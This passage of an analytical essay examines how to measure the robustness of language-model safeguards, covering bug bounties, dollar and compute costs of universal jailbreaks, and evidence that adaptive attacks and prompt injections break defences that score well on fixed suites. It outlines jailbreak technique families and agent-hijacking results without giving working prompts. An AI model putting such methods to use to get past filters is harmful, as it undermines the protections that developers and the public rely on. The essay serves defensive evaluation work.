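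Attackers working for low pay may not do very good work, since skilled ones can earn a steady income elsewhere. Organisers have been raising their prizes. Anthropic increased its maximum from $15,000 to $35,000 over its bounties, and moved money away from partial breaks to encourage universal ones. It also began giving attackers sample questions with marking schemes, which improved the reports and saved time on judging.

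Not every version of a defence needs a bounty. Anthropic develops its filters quickly with automated tests and brings in human attackers periodically, because it found that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting, in which a filter improves on the test but not in general. A research programme could do the same and save the human attackers for the end of each phase, when the money is at stake.

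### Results that nobody can repeat

Nobody can repeat a bounty exactly, because the attackers differ each time and the organisers also change the setup. Between its campaigns, Anthropic changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and made access easier.

Anthropic partly addresses this by comparing breaks per thousand queries instead of total breaks, which adjusts for campaign size. It counts only queries from people whose messages the filter refused more than 5% of the time, so that idle users don't make the defence look stronger than it is. However, the rate doesn't adjust for differences in skill, and it rests on only 13 breaks for the older design and one for the production version. If both designs were equally easy to break, and the 14 breaks fell at random among the queries, the production version would still have one break or none about 15% of the time. The improvement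 is probably real, since the production version fixes known weaknesses, but these counts alone are weak evidence for it.

Organisers can also save the attacks and reuse them. Anthropic kept about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks it had never used in training, and replayed them to compare later designs. This gives every design the same test, but it turns the human attacks into a fixed suite that can't adapt to new defences.

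A funder could compare two teams more fairly by having the same people attack both filters during the same weeks, with half of them starting on each. This controls for attacker skill and spreads the benefit of practice evenly. It doesn't help when a single team has to pass on its own, or when results are compared from one year to the next.

The objection also applies much less to failures than to passes, because a successful jailbreak leaves a record that a team can read to confirm that the filter failed. In its first test, for example, Anthropic retrieved the exact exchanges behind the stronger reports and graded them again. A pass can't be checked this way because no single exchange demonstrates it. A team that loses its funding after a confirmed break may think it was unlucky in the attackers it faced, but it can't deny that the weakness was real.

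### The shortage of skilled attackers

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run a public contest platform called the Arena since September 2024. In its first competition, attackers broke some open models within minutes, and the better-guarded models usually lasted no more than about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that breaking models has since become harder. Models resist attacks better, and many targets are now agents, which browse the web and act for their users. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than persuading a chatbot to break its rules.

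Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them interested.

Gray Swan has responded by paying more and training people. It relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest competition so far, which offers $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are funding the prizes, and new scenarios are released each week until 2 November. A person has to direct each agent in the tests, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent faces a ban. The Arena also offers training certificates, beginners' challenges between competitions, and a route into professional testing for the best performers. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate,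 even from a non-technical field, could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

His business depends on finding such people, so he is likely to be somewhat optimistic. The Melbourne lawyer shows that talented attackers can come from unexpected backgrounds, and Anthropic was probably right to admit newcomers alongside professionals. But a survival gate depends more on the best attackers than on the average ones, and competent beginners might well have failed to break the two-stage filter. If the best attackers are scarce, a defence can survive because they were unavailable to test it. A funder that wants 500 hours of their time should book it when writing the contract and specify the level of experience it is paying for.

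## The case for measuring what a break costs

A funder that books 500 hours with the best attackers should probably expect them to get in. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. A survival gate with a generous time limit would have failed all of them, even though some were much harder to break than others. One system took an expert about ten minutes to break, while another released six months later took over seven hours. A gate that records only whether the attackers got in would not show this improvement, which anyone funding research on filters would want to know about.

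The hypothetical $10,000 gate could detect it, and a team could raise the price from one phase to the next without having to claim that its filter is unbreakable.

### Strength as an amount of work

Cryptographers have long described ciphers by how much work it takes to break them, because an attacker can break almost any cipher by trying every key. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, few enough for purpose-built machines to search. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has about five sextillion (5 × 10²¹) times as many, and nobody has enough computers or electricity to try them all.

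Security engineers call the resources needed to break a defense its work factor, and Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, want researchers to measure it for language models too. They argue that an imperfect filter is enough if breaking it takes more resources than the break is worth to realistic attackers. AISI adds that a temporary obstacle can be worth having, because delaying misuse that requires few resources gives governments and others time to prepare for a new ability.

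The minimum cost of a break is harder to establish for a chatbot filter than for a cipher. Cryptographers can count a cipher's keys and have spent decades looking for shortcuts in widely used ciphers, but nobody can count the possible attacks on a filter. If testers spend $10,000 before they find a universal jailbreak, they have shown that one costs at most $10,000, since someone else may know a cheaper method. The hypothetical gate requires that a jailbreak cost at least $10,000, which no test can establish for every possible attacker. A measured cost applies only to a particular method of attack, so the gate has to specify the method.

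### Success rates and repeated tries

A low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can easily retry. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, and a script can send 100 messages within an hour.

Putting a price on each try reveals improvements that look small in percentage points. If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average. At 50 cents a try, a success costs an average of $50 when p is 1%. Cutting p to 0.01% lowers the success rate by only about one percentage point but raises the average cost to $5,000.

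The calculation fails if the tries aren't independent. If one stored attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but trying every attack once is certain to succeed, while repeating one of the 99 never will. A tester therefore needs to report whether the 100 tries repeat one attack or use 100 different ones.

Some published results now include the number of tries. Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena contests, has a public tracker that counts a prompt injection as successful if it works within 15 tries. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every try were independent and equally likely to work, those rates would imply about 0.16% and 17% for a single try. The gap between the two models is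 about 40-fold over 15 tries but would be about 110-fold on one, so the size of a model's lead depends on the number of tries allowed.

### Expert hours at AISI

AISI measures effort by how long its experts take to break a system. For biological misuse, that time rose roughly 40-fold, from ten minutes on an earlier system to seven hours on a later one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, but the tester used an already public attack on the earlier system, whereas the later one required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer to develop a similar attack.

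Progress has been uneven across models and types of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Xander Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with downloadable weights can be jailbroken quickly, because an attacker can remove the refusal training and switch off any separate monitor. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies do on their defences, and it found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attacks from a public contest. A gate for a chemical-weapons filter should use times measured on chemical-weapons requests, because the same model's time in another domain could be very different.

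Davies himself calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one search by one team, and luck greatly affects how long a search takes. If two models were equally hard to break, and the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every minute, the second would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about 2% of comparisons. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. AISI's testers presumably also get faster with practice, which would make later models look weaker than they are.

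The ten minutes also left out the work of whoever first discovered the public attack. Finding a jailbreak takes separate effort from reusing one, and once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the next attacker may need almost no effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, alongside two scores for severity. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

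### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Outsiders cannot easily compare one institute's hours with anybody else's results. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, offered one in July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated in dollars what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for four leading models.

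FAR.AI started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include story framings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text, and they combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then chose another 500 that seemed likely to work, without tailoring them to any one model.

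The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests whose content is dangerous in itself, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three rounds. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least 12 of another 24. FAR.AI ran the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them in any one domain.

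| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert's choices raised Grok's rate from 6% to 77% of combinations, and Gemini's from 2% to 46%. The prices come from the random search, so an experienced attacker would probably pay less. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, which fits AISI's finding that companies defend that domain best.

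The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed successes at the same rate on every request, a combination that worked on 90% of them would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The judge could conceivably have missed a jailbreak on the stronger models too, although the 200 answers that people checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real successes.

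### How FAR.AI works out a price

FAR.AI calculates the average cost per universal jailbreak by dividing what it spent running the random combinations against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, an average of $58 across 63 jailbreaks implies total spending of roughly $3,700.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop early, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who does. This attacker tries a combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. They chose 103 because it is enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is:

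cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N ÷ W) × D

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, N is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. The 95 is 103 minus the eight requests already used. D adjusts for near-copies, and equals 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they overlap. With invented values of 5 cents a query, s = 5%, one success per 100 combinations and D = 1.5, the cost is about $96. Adjusting for near-copies is debatable, because someone drawing at random needs as many draws to hit one of ten near-copies as to hit one of ten different attacks.

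When the search finds nothing, there is no average to calculate, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to give a lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share that work is probably below 3 in 1,000, because at that rate 1,000 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. An attacker would therefore need at least 333 draws on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the bound.

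The tester's budget limits the bound, however strong the model is. The bound comes to about a third of the cost of testing the whole pool, so certifying the hypothetical $10,000 gate this way would require spending about $30,000 without finding a break. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for every model and domain where it found no break, so the figure can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

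The bound also applies only to the average cost. If the true rate is 3 in 1,000, an attacker still has a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in the first 100 draws, for less than a third of the average cost.

Different definitions of cost give very different prices for the same weakness. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price at $24, which appears to be the simple average. An attacker who stops at the first confirmed jailbreak pays $206, and one who skips the eight-request check pays $954. Raising the success rate required of a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated cost, because confirming the jailbreak takes fewer requests, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. Timm and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings they tried. I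 would trust the ranking much more than the dollar amounts, but a gate with a dollar threshold depends on the amounts.

### A fixed suite with a price attached

The leaderboard's unit is money, but its attacks are still a fixed suite. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to a model's responses because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. A low price is therefore good evidence of weakness, because somebody found the jailbreaks, but a high price shows only that these techniques, combined in these ways, didn't work. AISI's adaptive testers, who had privileged access, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of their own tests.

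The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the pay of anyone skilled enough to build them. But an expert may be much cheaper than a random search. AISI's seven hours, at an assumed $200 an hour, come to $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for its strongest models. The two figures don't contradict each other, because AISI worked on a different, older system, but a sensible attacker would use whichever method was cheaper.

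FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Version 1.0 covers the five domains and defines a base set of common jailbreak techniques, along with ways to combine them. A developer meets it by deploying "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI suggests several ways to get there:

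- monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity
- filter inputs and outputs separately from the model
- train the model to put its developer's instructions above a user's
- test combinations of attacks as well as single ones

Timm and colleagues call the standard a floor. Meeting it doesn't make a model secure, but a model that fails it lacks protection that other companies already have in production. That makes it a reasonable release gate, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. It is less useful as a research gate, since a new kind of defence ought to do better than what companies already deploy. The standard also sets no minimum price. FAR.AI's cost tables label anything under $500 weak and anything over $5,000 strong, but those labels are separate from the standard.

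### Computational pressure

A price in dollars changes whenever a company changes what it charges, and a time in hours depends on who is attacking. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic operations that an attack requires, which they call computational pressure. They add up the operations from four sources:

- running the target model, to get answers or test possible wordings
- calculating gradients, which show how changes in the input would shift the output
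- running a second model that writes or rewrites the attack, if there is one
- running the judge that decides whether the attack worked

Running a model once takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens. Calculating gradients takes about an additional two times that number. The researchers allow the attack up to ten steps per request. For each step limit, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has worked against the average number of operations used so far. They then find the computation needed to reach 50% success and calculate how efficiently the attack turns computation into successes.

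One study compared three attacks on ten fairly small open models. One attack picks from eight ready-made templates, another (PAIR) has a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the third (GCG) tests 128 candidate wordings at every step. By success rate, PAIR was the stronger attack against a version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, succeeding on 75% of requests compared with 67% for the templates. But the templates reached 50% after about 41 trillion operations, compared with 80 trillion for PAIR and 521 trillion for GCG, so an attacker paying for computation would start with the templates.

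The ranking of models can change as well. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under PAIR, the original resisted better at small budgets and the safety-trained version at larger ones. GCG never reached a 50% success rate against the original, but it did against the safety-trained version, after 189 trillion operations. The funder's choice of attack and budget could therefore affect which model passes a gate. For the safety-trained model, the compute needed to reach 50% also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

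Some attacks never reach the target success rate, however much compute they use. When GCG attacks developed on a very small model were reused on a larger one, their success rate rose quickly to about 15% and then levelled off. More compute on the same method would not have helped, so a cost gate needs a rule for attacks that stall.

The unit also favours large models because its formula includes the target's size. A bigger model is rated harder to attack even if the attacker needs the same number of steps. Between the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study and one about 15 times larger, the measured effort for GCG rose 20-fold, and much of that must come from size alone. The measured effort for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold.

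The absolute numbers are doubtful too. One call to the judge should take about 32 trillion operations by the paper's formula and stated text lengths, but the reported total for breaking the smallest model with templates is only 8.2 trillion. A funder could use the method to compare attacks, but shouldn't copy a threshold from the results.

Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test attacks designed for a particular defence, which they note would probably require less computation. Their measure also captures almost no human effort. An AISI expert who spends seven hours thinking and sends a few dozen messages uses very little computation, so a filter that is very hard for that expert to break would look easy to break by this measure.

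## Do scores on fixed suites predict resistance to new attacks?

Running 400 stored attacks costs far less than hiring experts, so a funder would prefer to use the score instead. That works only if defences that score well also tend to resist attackers who adapt. Even if the scores only roughly rank defences by resistance, the funder could use them to pick finalists and pay experts to attack only those.

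So far, a bad score looks trustworthy and a good one mostly doesn't.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem first. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many papers proposed defences that did well against the standard attacks of the day. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradients that standard attacks follow. This made pictures that fool the classifier harder for those attacks to find, but did not eliminate them. Using attacks designed for each defence, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

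Some researchers responded by adapting the attacks when they tested their own defences, but these tests could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen newer defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen partly for teaching purposes, so the count isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But it does suggest that a defender's own adaptive test is a poor substitute for an outsider's.

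Nasr and colleagues think that language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago, because most papers reuse old prompts or run general-purpose attacks without adapting them. Adapting attacks is also harder for language models than for images. Researchers found algorithms that need little compute and break image defences far better than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people still regularly beat them.

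### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published the largest demonstration of the problem for language models. They took 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked them with four families of method:

- gradient-based attacks, which calculate which changes of wording should help
- reinforcement learning, in which a second model writes attacks and learns from its score
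- search, which keeps the most promising attempts and varies them
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition

For each of the 12 defences, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
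| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case bypassed, 95% |

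MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection against agents. The adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time on the same benchmark. A gate that allowed a success rate of up to 5% for the fixed attacks would have passed this defence, even though it gave almost no protection against the adaptive search.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human attackers collectively in 100%. This compares one program with the pooled efforts of many people, but a funder that replaced its human attackers with the search would still have missed successful attacks in nearly a third of these cases.

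Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, since they followed each original paper's test procedure. PIGuard, at 71%, therefore isn't necessarily the strongest of the 12. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Two defences that ended up at 95% might have taken very different amounts of effort to break.

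The study therefore proves that a defence with a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed suite can still fail almost completely against new attacks. It can't show whether fixed scores rank defences correctly, because most of the original scores were close to zero and most of the new ones close to 100%, so the defences differed too little to rank. Nasr and colleagues say that defences reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. If that held generally, a very good score would be a mild warning sign, but the study can't establish this from 12 defences chosen to cover a range of techniques.

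### Prompt injection against agents

Government testers had found a similar gap in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the testers' strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers.

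The gap isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked strongest against fixed attacks. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 11.5 percentage points.

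Part of that gap may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset", because running everything would have cost too much. If those 40 were easier to attack, the fixed attacks would also have scored higher on them. Rerunning the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap remains. The small sample also makes the rates imprecise. For example, 20 successes in 40 gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%.

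He and colleagues also proposed their own defence, RETA, which kept each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, much better than the older defences did. But they ran those attacks themselves, and the thirteen broken image defences are a good reason to wait until someone else has tried to break RETA.

The adaptive attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 96% for Nasr and colleagues but no more than 50% for He and colleagues. Both studies used AgentDojo, but with different base models, cases and attackers. So there is no single adaptive success rate for a fixed score to predict. A fixed score could be a decent guide to what a modest automated attacker will achieve but a very poor one to what 500 motivated people will.

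### More tries or better tries?

Adaptive attackers usually get more attempts as well as feedback, so the extra attempts may explain most of their advantage over fixed attacks. If so, a funder could keep its fixed suite and run each attack more times.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives some evidence on this from 21 scenarios in which an attacking model tries to make a defending model break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving a paper on forged authority. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can see how its earlier attempts went, while the defender doesn't remember earlier rounds. Three models played both roles over 945 battles.

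| Defending model | Attacker succeeds in the first round | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The first-round attacks aren't a stored suite, because the attacking model writes them on the spot, but they resemble one in that nobody has yet learned anything from the defender. (An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different totals, of 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.)

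The table alone doesn't show that learning from earlier attempts helps attackers. Each model defended 315 battles, and no successes in 315 first rounds is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 1%. At a 1% rate, fifteen independent tries would produce at least one success about 14% of the time, which is more than the attackers achieved against Claude or GPT-5.4. Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of learning directly on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same 15 tries and no memory of them won none. On those scenarios at least, running the same kind of attack more often would have missed the weaknesses.

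The researchers also turned successful attacks into something like a fixed suite. They saved the messages from 62 winning battles and replayed each sequence three times against each model. The replays worked only 67% of the time against the model that had originally lost, and 12% of the time against the other two. Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A stored attack is therefore informative mainly about the system it was developed on, and a new defence gets an easier test than the old one did.

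The mix of attacks in a suite can also change which model ranks as safer. When Jain and colleagues ran more battles on two scenarios, Claude gave up a protected password in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3 of 60. With forged authority, Claude gave way in none of 60 battles and Gemini in 26. A suite made up mostly of password attacks would therefore rank Gemini as safer, while mostly forgeries would reverse the order. Across all the scenarios, the earlier abstract reports a Kendall's W of 0.21, where 1 would mean that every scenario ranks the defenders identically and 0 that the rankings show no agreement.

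Defences can be just as uneven across attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attacks' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to zero in the forged-authority scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. A team whose suite was made up of forged-authority attacks could therefore report in good faith that this defence had solved the problem.

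### GPT-5.6 Sol under two kinds of test

Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, look like another case of a model scoring well on a fixed set of attacks despite a weakness. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with its prepared combinations of attacks, but AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, as OpenAI reported in the model's system card.

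The two teams didn't test the same thing, though. AISI attacked a series of pre-launch versions. FAR.AI published its results 20 days after the system card. If it tested the launch version, OpenAI had already patched that version's safeguards against the jailbreaks found by AISI and four private testing companies. Both results predate the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in August with what it describes as the same safeguards.

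OpenAI's account of AISI's universal jailbreaks concerns cybersecurity, so it has no bearing on FAR.AI's clean results for chemical or biological weapons. Both teams tested cybersecurity, but FAR.AI counted answers to harmful requests, whereas some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI also had a privileged view of the monitor and knew the exact wording of its policy. FAR.AI's simulated attacker had neither advantage.

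This leaves two explanations. OpenAI's repairs may have made the released system much harder to break, in which case FAR.AI's result is roughly right. Or experts who adapt their attacks could still break it, and FAR.AI's combinations didn't include the right kind of attack. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which favours the second explanation, but that is only a forecast. AISI could check by attacking the launch version again, seeing only what a customer sees.

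FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the result is not a certificate of safety and that it withheld some attacks. A funder that used the leaderboard as a gate would have to remember this when a model passed.

### Where fixed scores do carry information

The objections to fixed suites apply almost entirely to good scores. A bad score predicts poor resistance to new attacks very well, because an adaptive attacker can always start with the stored attacks. If 30 of the 400 get through the hypothetical chemical-weapons filter, and the judge is right about them, a real attacker with the same access can use at least those 30 and may find more by adapting. A funder can therefore reject the filter without hiring a red team.

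FAR.AI's results also give some support to using fixed scores to rank models. The four models ranked in the same order against the random combinations and the expert-chosen ones. The evidence is limited because there were only four models and the expert drew on the same techniques.

Fixed scores may therefore separate careless defences from careful ones without distinguishing among the careful ones. In OpenAI's own tests of known prompt injections delivered through connected apps, its models' robustness scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2 and 1.000 for GPT-5.5. The first jump very probably reflects a real improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 1.000, so the test can't show whether it is more robust than GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since added an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which keeps learning new attacks. Suites also become less useful as they age, which worsens the bunching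 of scores near the maximum.

Some perfect scores have survived adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions. An automated attacker tried to extract them, sending ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was an output filter, which used ordinary program code to block any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

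Unlike the defences that broke, the filter applies a text-matching rule to the model's output, so a prompt that gets the model to reveal a password doesn't change what the rule matches. The filter also checks for only a short list of items, whereas a filter on incoming messages has to cover every possible way of asking.

However, the experiment is weaker than the headline number makes it look. Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching the replies for text from the instructions, which is almost exactly what the filter does. They acknowledge that any leak that got past the filter by rewording or encoding a secret would probably have escaped the scoring too, so a result of zero leaks was close to guaranteed. The total number of attacks is also unclear, since they describe six runs of 5,000 each, which would make 30,000. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

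The defences that broke are arguably the more useful part of the study. One of them, which places security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions, leaked in only 0.4% of attacks over the first 25 rounds, and those leaks were trivial. It would pass a gate set at "under 1%", yet in round 277 it leaked nearly everything. Two other defences had collapsed by round 49. In every case the break came suddenly after a long quiet period, and the early score did not indicate how long the defence would last.

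Other, more ambitious defences move security outside the model, using fixed rules to decide which actions an agent may take. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) list CaMeL, FIDES, Progent, RTBAS and FORGE, and note that several report almost eliminating attacks on AgentDojo. None of the five was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and He and colleagues left this type of defence out of their comparison. The near-zero scores deserve more credit than MetaSecAlign's 2% because there is a reason to expect them to carry over to new attacks. If the rules forbid an agent to send money to a new account, an attacker should not be able to get around them by rewording an email.

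Trust in the defence should rest mostly on the reason it works, not on its score, and should extend only to what the rule covers. Nobody can write a short list of forbidden text for chemical weapons, because the same help can take endless forms. The hypothetical filter has to judge meaning, as the broken defences did, so its score deserves much less trust.

### What would settle the question

The direct way to find out is to take many defences, score them all on one fixed suite, let independent attackers adapt to each, and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation does this with one number. If no two defences tie, it is

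ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of defences and d is the difference between a defence's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the orders match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. If five filters rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the suite and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 against adaptive attackers, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

The study would need many defences. With 12 defences and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the suite could be a useless predictor or an excellent one. With 50, the interval narrows to roughly 0.25 to 0.7. The sample should include both mediocre and good defences, all tested under the same threat model and attacker budget. The attackers shouldn't know the suite scores, because they might try less hard against defences that look strong. Since strong attackers break nearly everything,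 the researchers should rank defences by the effort needed to break them instead of by attack success rate. They should also report results separately for teams that trained on the suite, since those teams' scores are probably less informative.

Even a good correlation between suite scores and survival might not justify using the suite as a gate. Suppose the researchers test 60 filters, of which 30 pass the suite and 30 fail. If three of the 30 that passed survive the adaptive attackers and none of the others do, the passing group is the better half, but nine in ten of the passes are false. The funder needs to know the share of false passes at least as much as the overall correlation, along with the correlation among only the filters that passed.

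Testing 50 defences at 500 expert hours each would cost $5 million, assuming $200 an hour. Automated attackers would be cheaper, but evidence from Nasr and colleagues suggests they would fail to break some defences that people can break, and a funder most needs the right answer about those defences.

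## How fast do robustness results go out of date?

If someone paid for that study and found that scores on the suite predicted resistance well, a funder who relied on the finding two years later would be applying it to new models and to attackers with new methods. A single score can also go out of date. If the hypothetical chemical-weapons filter let through three of its 400 stored attacks in January, the funder needs to know whether that score still indicates how well the filter resists attacks in December.

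### Four causes of decay

A fixed attack suite can lose its value in four ways. People invent new kinds of attack. Developers train against the published items. Copies of the items spread online and end up in training data by accident. And as defences improve, their scores bunch at the top, so the suite can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

A tester can partly separate these causes by adding two sets of attacks, one made the same way as the old items and one of a newer kind.

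| Cause | Success of published items | Success of fresh items made the same way | Success of newer kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack | Unchanged | Unchanged | High |
| Training on the items | Falls after safety training | Falls less | Little change |
| Leaks into training data | Shifts when a new base model arrives, for items older than its data | Little change | Little change |
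| Bunching | Near zero for every good defence | Near zero for every good defence | May still vary |

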